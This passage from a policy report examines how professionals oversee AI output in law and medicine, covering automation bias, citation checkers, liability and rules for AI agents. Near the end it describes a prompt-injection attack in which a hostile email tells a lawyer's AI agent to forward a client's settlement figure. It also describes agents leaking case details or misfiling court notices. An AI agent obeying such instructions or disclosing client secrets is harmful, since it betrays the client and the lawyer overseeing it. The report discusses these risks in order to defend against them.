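Many of these overrides are appropriate. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 alerts in outpatient care, of which doctors overrode about 53%. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about 53% of them appropriate, but the share varied greatly by type of alert. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts, and 92% of the sampled overrides were appropriate. They overrode 78% of alerts about kidney function, but only 12% of the sampled overrides were appropriate. At those rates, doctors wrongly overrode about 69 of every 100 kidney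 alerts.

Doctors dismissed the useful alerts about as often as the useless ones. This habit may have a similar cause to automation bias, though it looks like the opposite. People learn how reliable a tool usually is and apply that lesson to everything it produces, so they learn to ignore an alert system that is usually wrong and to agree with an AI assistant that is usually right. Bad alerts can also mislead doctors who pay attention to them. *Black Box Warning* cites an experiment in which erroneous alerts increased prescribing errors overall.

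### Does relying on AI erode skill?

A professional who stops practicing a task may lose the skill needed to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss at four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software highlights possible polyps, growths that can become cancerous, on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

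Before they began using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, the kind of polyp that matters most, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they began using it, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The researchers suggest that regular use had made the doctors less attentive or less motivated when the AI was off. The six-point fall would mean that about six more patients in every hundred left with an undetected adenoma.

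The study cannot establish that AI caused the decline because it had no comparison with centers that never introduced AI. Anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. The centers performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors find less. Examinations with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate. A busier schedule or healthier patients could explain the lower rates both with and without AI, while loss of skill would not easily explain the lower rate with it.

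Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. The Minnesota law students who had first worked with AI did better than the others on a later analysis that everyone wrote without it, perhaps because they started with better notes. But that was a single exercise by students, so it doesn't rule out a slow decline among experienced practitioners. A hospital could check for such a decline by randomly assigning some doctors to regular sessions without AI, then testing everyone unaided after a year or two.

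### Cheap and costly checks

Some errors take a minute to find, while others take nearly as long as doing the work again.

| Error | How to find it | What the check takes |
|---|---|---|
| A cited case does not exist | Look up the citation | A minute and a good database |
| A quotation is not in the case | Search the text of the opinion | A few minutes and access to the opinion |
| A real case does not support the point | Read the relevant part | Legal training and perhaps 15 minutes |
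| A brief omits an important contrary case | Research the question again | Much of the time the AI saved |
| A design rests on a false assumption | Identify the assumption and recalculate | An engineer's expertise, for minutes or weeks |

The citation rules in Florida and California deal best with the first two. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation proves little, because the case must also support the claim in the right jurisdiction, on the right date and at the relevant stage of the lawsuit. In one example from Magesh and colleagues, LexisNexis's tool applied the standard from a real abortion case that the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

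A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the Westlaw and Lexis AI tools about the insanity defense. The answers sounded reasonable and cited real cases, but only by reading the cases could the defender tell that they did not say what the tools claimed.

Reading every cited source takes a lot of time. Suppose AI drafts a memo in five minutes that would have taken a lawyer five hours, and the memo cites 15 cases. Confirming that the cases exist takes perhaps half an hour. Reading the relevant part of each, at 15 minutes a case, takes almost four hours. A careful lawyer may therefore save only an hour, and a client who expects a bill for one hour is in effect asking the lawyer only to confirm that the cases exist.

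How hard it is to check a citation also depends on access to legal databases. Liu and colleagues found that software checkers could not reliably detect wrong page references, partly because the page numbers of many opinions are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis. A solo lawyer whose cheap subscription lacks those page numbers faces the same obstacle.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people tend to defer more to AI when its answers are harder to verify. It also reports that giving users the AI's reasons does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes makes them trust wrong advice more. Professionals may therefore check least where their expertise matters most. For example, a lawyer may be less likely to question a weak argument, which only an expert can spot, than an invented case, which a quick search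 will catch.

### When the assistant is better than the checker

The person checking work normally knows more than whoever produced it, but that is no longer always true. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference well within chance, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

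Later trials found larger benefits for doctors, but still no clear advantage over the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but the combination did not automatically beat the AI alone. Written cases favor the AI because someone has already chosen and organized the relevant facts. With a real patient, the doctor has to decide what to ask and notice what the patient leaves out.

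A checker can make good advice worse. Suppose that in 100 cases the AI is right in 90 and the doctor, working alone, in 75. Both are right in 70 cases and both are wrong in five. In the other 25, only the AI is right in 20 and only the doctor in five. If, when the two disagree, the doctor accepts correct advice and resists wrong advice about 65% of the time, roughly as the physicians in Chanda's study did, the doctor ends up right in about 86 of the 100 cases. That is about 11 more than the doctor would get right alone, but about four fewer than if the doctor had accepted every answer.

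Automatically accepting an AI's output would be a poor rule in practice, because nobody would notice if its accuracy dropped or if it had the wrong patient's record. A professional can find some errors without redoing the AI's work or being better than the AI at diagnosis or research. A doctor may know that a patient stopped taking a drug that is still on the record, and a lawyer may know that the client wants to settle. An engineer can test a result against a basic rule, as a hand calculation would have done at Sleipner.

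Choosing between two plausible diagnoses is different, because the professional can only weigh their own judgment against the AI's. Under the state medical boards' policy, doctors should have a reason for rejecting an AI recommendation. In the 100 imagined cases, when the doctor and the AI disagreed and only one of them was right, the doctor would be wrong four times out of five but would usually have a reason to give.

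## What can supplement individual competence in overseeing AI?

Even a conscientious professional who checks AI output alone will miss some errors. Software can do some of the checking, and regulators can make employers or the tool's developer responsible for some of the rest. Each option has a precedent, but the evidence for most of them is limited.

### Automatic citation checks

Programs that check legal citations mostly work in two stages. Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations In Legal Briefs* (2026) describes RealityCheck, from the software company BriefCatch. RealityCheck first compares each citation's volume, court and case name with legal databases, without using AI. An AI model then assesses whether the quoted words appear in the opinion and whether the opinion supports the point it is cited for. The program shows the lawyer a green, yellow or red label beside each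 citation.

The first stage is quick and works well. For LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), a journalist ran a similar product on the citations from *Mata v. Avianca*. It flagged every invented case in about 50 seconds and also caught fakes the journalist had planted in an old brief. Those were only demonstrations, but looking up a citation is a simple task for software. A firm that ran such a program before every filing would catch most invented cases.

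The second stage is much less reliable. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appellate briefs and added AI-written case summaries. GPT-5, working as an agent with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct, was 55.0%. If the F1 score was calculated in the usual way, only about 41% of the flags pointed to a real error.

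Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested how well fourteen model configurations catch citation errors. When he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When he kept the right case but changed the page, they caught only 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a page that discussed the right topic even if it did not support the claim. Telling them to check the cited page helped but also produced more false alarms.

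| Model, tested on court opinions | Wrong pages caught | Good citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% |

Newer models probably do better, but the more capable models in Verma's test did not always beat the others. False alarms waste a lot of time because most citations are good. Suppose a court clerk uses a checker with GPT-5.4's error rates on 1,000 citations, ten of which point to the wrong page. It would catch six of the ten and wrongly flag about 130 good ones. At 15 minutes each, the clerk would need 34 hours to read all the flagged citations.

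Verma also reproduces an error from a real filing, which cited the first *Zubulake* opinion for a quotation about lawyers' duty to monitor compliance. The quotation is not in that opinion, although Scheindlin wrote something similar in her fifth *Zubulake* opinion. A database lookup would not catch the error, because the case exists and the citation is correct.

Courts could run the same checks. BriefCatch offers RealityCheck to its federal and state court clients, and Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen documents at or before filing. Screening would particularly help people without lawyers, who often have no access to a commercial database. In Canada, CanLII, a free database of most court opinions, makes manual checking easier for them, but it does not allow automated agents.

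The strongest objection is that a green label on a citation may discourage lawyers from reading the case. Automation bias applies to checking software as much as to drafting software, and the second stage is weakest on the errors that only reading would catch. One answer is for the program to show only red and yellow flags, so that it never marks a citation as safe.

### Duties on firms and hospitals

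Supervision rules make managers responsible for some of what their staff do. Under Model Rule 5.1, partners must make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that give reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers follow the conduct rules. Rule 5.3 sets a similar duty for supervising nonlawyers. In 2012, its title changed from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance", which fits software better.

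California's proposed notes would require managers to make reasonable efforts to set internal policies on AI. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also calls for periodic training and for updating policies as the tools change. Junior lawyers must not use AI improperly even if a supervisor tells them to.

A firm can take precautions that an individual usually can't, such as blocking public chatbots on office computers or having a second person open every cited case before a filing goes out. It can also keep records. LawSites' *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) describes a report that links to each citation, so the lawyer who signs can see any flagged problem in context. Morris (2026), a California lawyer responding in a personal capacity to the state bar's draft notes, argues in *Supplemental Public Comment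 on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals* that firms should be able to audit consequential uses of AI but should not have to preserve every prompt.

Hospitals can test a tool on their own patients. In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan evaluated a widely used program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. An individual doctor could not easily have discovered this, because doctors rarely learn how often a program misses other doctors' patients.

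Requiring an organization to have a procedure does not ensure that staff follow it well. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals that had agreed to take part, and deaths fell from 1.5% of operations to 0.8%. Ontario then made its hospitals report publicly how often they used such a checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared 101 of those hospitals before and after they adopted one. Deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, although the hospitals reported almost complete compliance. A rule that every law firm must have an AI policy could easily have the same result, with high reported compliance and little or no improvement in outcomes.

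Organizational duties also do little for people who work alone, and about half the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample of fabricated-citation cases were solo practices. Enforcement is another problem, because most US states discipline only individual lawyers, though New York and New Jersey can also discipline firms. England and Wales regulate both lawyers and firms.

### Approving the tool

Aviation regulators sometimes require evidence that a software tool works before engineers can rely on it. DO-330, a 2011 standard from the American aviation body RTCA, applies when a tool replaces a step in developing aircraft software and nobody checks its output. The team must specify what it will use the tool for and show that the tool does that job. Requirements are strictest for a tool that could introduce an error into software whose failure would be catastrophic, and lighter for one that could only fail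 to detect an error.

By this logic, a citation checker would need little approval if a lawyer still read every case, but much more if the lawyer relied on it instead. The professional rules on AI don't require approval of the tool itself because they assume a person will check its output. That assumption is weak for errors that professionals often miss.

A company selling clinical AI must tell the FDA what its device is for and, in most cases, show that it is as safe and effective as one already on the market. A significant change generally needs a new submission, but since 2022 the FDA has been able to approve a plan for future changes in advance.

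FDA approval does not guarantee that doctors will do better with a tool, because results also depend on how they use it in the clinic. In 1998 the agency approved the first software to mark suspicious areas on mammograms, and most American clinics eventually used such software. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 500,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it.

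General-purpose assistants fit both systems badly. An engineer can specify what a code-checking tool must do, but a lawyer may use the same chatbot to summarize a lease and draft a motion. The same request can produce different answers, so passing a test once is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software. The product also changes while keeping the same name. A firm that approved ChatGPT in mid-2024, based on the version that Liu and colleagues found least likely to fabricate citations, would have been relying on an outdated test by late 2025.

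Less formal approval might work better. Midpage's *Public Comment on Proposed Amendments to the California Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) distinguishes assistants that retrieve legal sources before answering from those that write from learned patterns alone. Midpage wants this distinction in guidance that the bar can easily update, not in the conduct rules. It sells the first kind of assistant, so it has a commercial interest, but its two tests are sensible: whether the tool links to the original documents, and whether a lawyer can trace each authority with reasonable effort. A firm could add a fixed set of its own questions and rerun them whenever the vendor changes the model.

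### Sharing liability with the vendor

A sign-off duty can put the blame on one person for failures that other people caused. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In her account, people blame the nearest human operator for an automated system's failure even when that operator had little control over it.

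In 2018, for example, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticized Uber's safety procedures. The driver was partly to blame, but Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever the automated system was driving, and only Uber could have changed that. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

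How well the argument applies to AI assistants depends on the error. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing has full control over the error, because looking up the case takes a minute. A doctor who accepts a plausible but wrong diagnosis from software that the hospital requires has much less control.

In the United States, companies that make drugs and medical devices can often meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. This rule leaves much of the responsibility with the professional, though in its decision on surgical robots the Washington court required the manufacturer to warn the hospital too. Vendors of general software usually limit their liability by contract, and a solo lawyer has little power to negotiate those terms.

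The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers injury and certain damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss. It could therefore help a patient or someone hurt in a building collapse, but not a client who lost a lawsuit.

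The main objection to vendor liability is that professionals may be less careful if they expect someone else to pay. Vendors also can't see how customers use a general-purpose assistant, so they would have to charge careful users for the mistakes of careless ones. Lawyers have begun to blame research tools for errors in their briefs, which Above the Law compares to blaming a vending machine for not serving a steak dinner. The comparison fits a free chatbot better than a product sold to lawyers for legal research. A reasonable division would make vendors liable for defects that a competent user could not detect and leave the quick checks to the professional. No study seems to have tested whether sharing liability this way reduces errors.

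### Rules for AI agents

AI agents weaken the assumption that a professional reads the output before it has any effect, because an agent can search files, choose among documents and send a message before anyone reviews its work. When the California Supreme Court wrote to the State Bar in August 2025, it also directed the bar to consider guidance on agents. Mohebbi and Brewer report that the bar's working group watched live demonstrations of agents as part of its review.

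The draft notes to the conduct rules, which followed in March 2026, did not mention agents. Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, argues that this leaves lawyers with two bad options: checking only the final document, which may miss errors in earlier steps, or retracing every step, which loses the time the agent saved. Stephens works for a legal services company and was criticizing the March wording, which the bar had already revised in June. But the new wording, which requires judgment over "all aspects" of using technology, does not resolve the problem. Morris points out that it could even require lawyers to review hidden operations that nobody can inspect, and proposes limiting the duty to the aspects that matter, with more review where the risk is greater.

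The bar put its detailed advice on agents in the Practical Guidance instead. Under that guidance, lawyers must limit and monitor an agent's access to email, calendars and client files, and oversee it more closely the more autonomy it has. They must not let it file anything in court on its own, or send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. The guidance is not binding, but it is specific enough for a firm to follow. The New York State Bar Association also has a separate guideline for "systems authorized to act."

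The Florida Bar has proposed firmer limits. Under its draft advisory opinion, AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment, according to Robert. Lawyers should also tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program or when an agent is recording a conversation. A bar committee is due to vote on the draft in the second week of December 2026, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

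A ban on particular tasks, such as taking a deposition, is easy to apply, since everyone in the room would know if an agent were doing it. But a ban covers less of the everyday risk, because an agent that only arranges the deposition could still reveal a client's secrets in the invitation.

### An agent that runs a lawyer's inbox

The Florida draft gives the example of an agent with broad access that manages a lawyer's calendar. It might read the lawyer's email, contact people about meetings, draft agendas and record the discussions. Suppose a lawyer asks such an agent to set up a settlement meeting with the opposing side.

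| What the agent does | Limit on access | When the lawyer approves | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads email about the meeting | This client's messages only, with no power to delete or archive | Not needed | Which messages it opened |
| Finds a free time | Free and busy times, without the names of other clients | Not needed | Any change to the calendar |
| Writes to the opposing lawyer | Only addresses on an approved list | Before each message goes out | The text, the recipient and who approved it |
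| Drafts an agenda | Only documents that the lawyer selects | Before anyone outside the firm sees it | Which documents it used |
| Records the meeting | Storage on the firm's own system | Before the meeting, once everyone present has agreed | Who agreed and when |

Approval matters most for messages to the opponent, because the lawyer can't take back a disclosure. An agent that has read the whole file might suggest a later date "so that our expert can finish", revealing to the opponent that the expert isn't ready. The lawyer would spot this in a two-line email in seconds. Moving an entry on the lawyer's own calendar is easy to undo and does not need approval.

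Asking the lawyer to approve every step would probably make them less careful. If the agent takes 60 actions a day and eight of them go outside the firm, a lawyer might properly read requests to approve those eight, but would probably click through all 60, as doctors do with drug alerts.

Limits on an agent's access protect the client even when the lawyer approves something carelessly. They also help against prompt injection, a risk that ordinary drafting tools pose less often. Anyone can email the lawyer, and a hostile email can contain hidden instructions for the agent, such as an order to forward the client's settlement figure. The attack does much less damage if the agent can't open the settlement file or write to unknown addresses.

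The lawyer can use the log to check the steps that nobody approved. If the agent takes 1,000 such steps in a month and gets 2% of them wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one mistake. If the lawyer finds one, they can look for similar mistakes and tighten the agent's access. This partly answers Stephens's dilemma, because the lawyer reviews some of the intermediate steps without redoing all of them.

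The hardest error to catch is a message that the agent should have shown the lawyer but didn't. The log may record that the agent opened a court notice and classed it as routine, but the lawyer might not look at that entry until after the deadline. The simplest protection is to send every message from a court straight to the lawyer, without having the agent sort them first.
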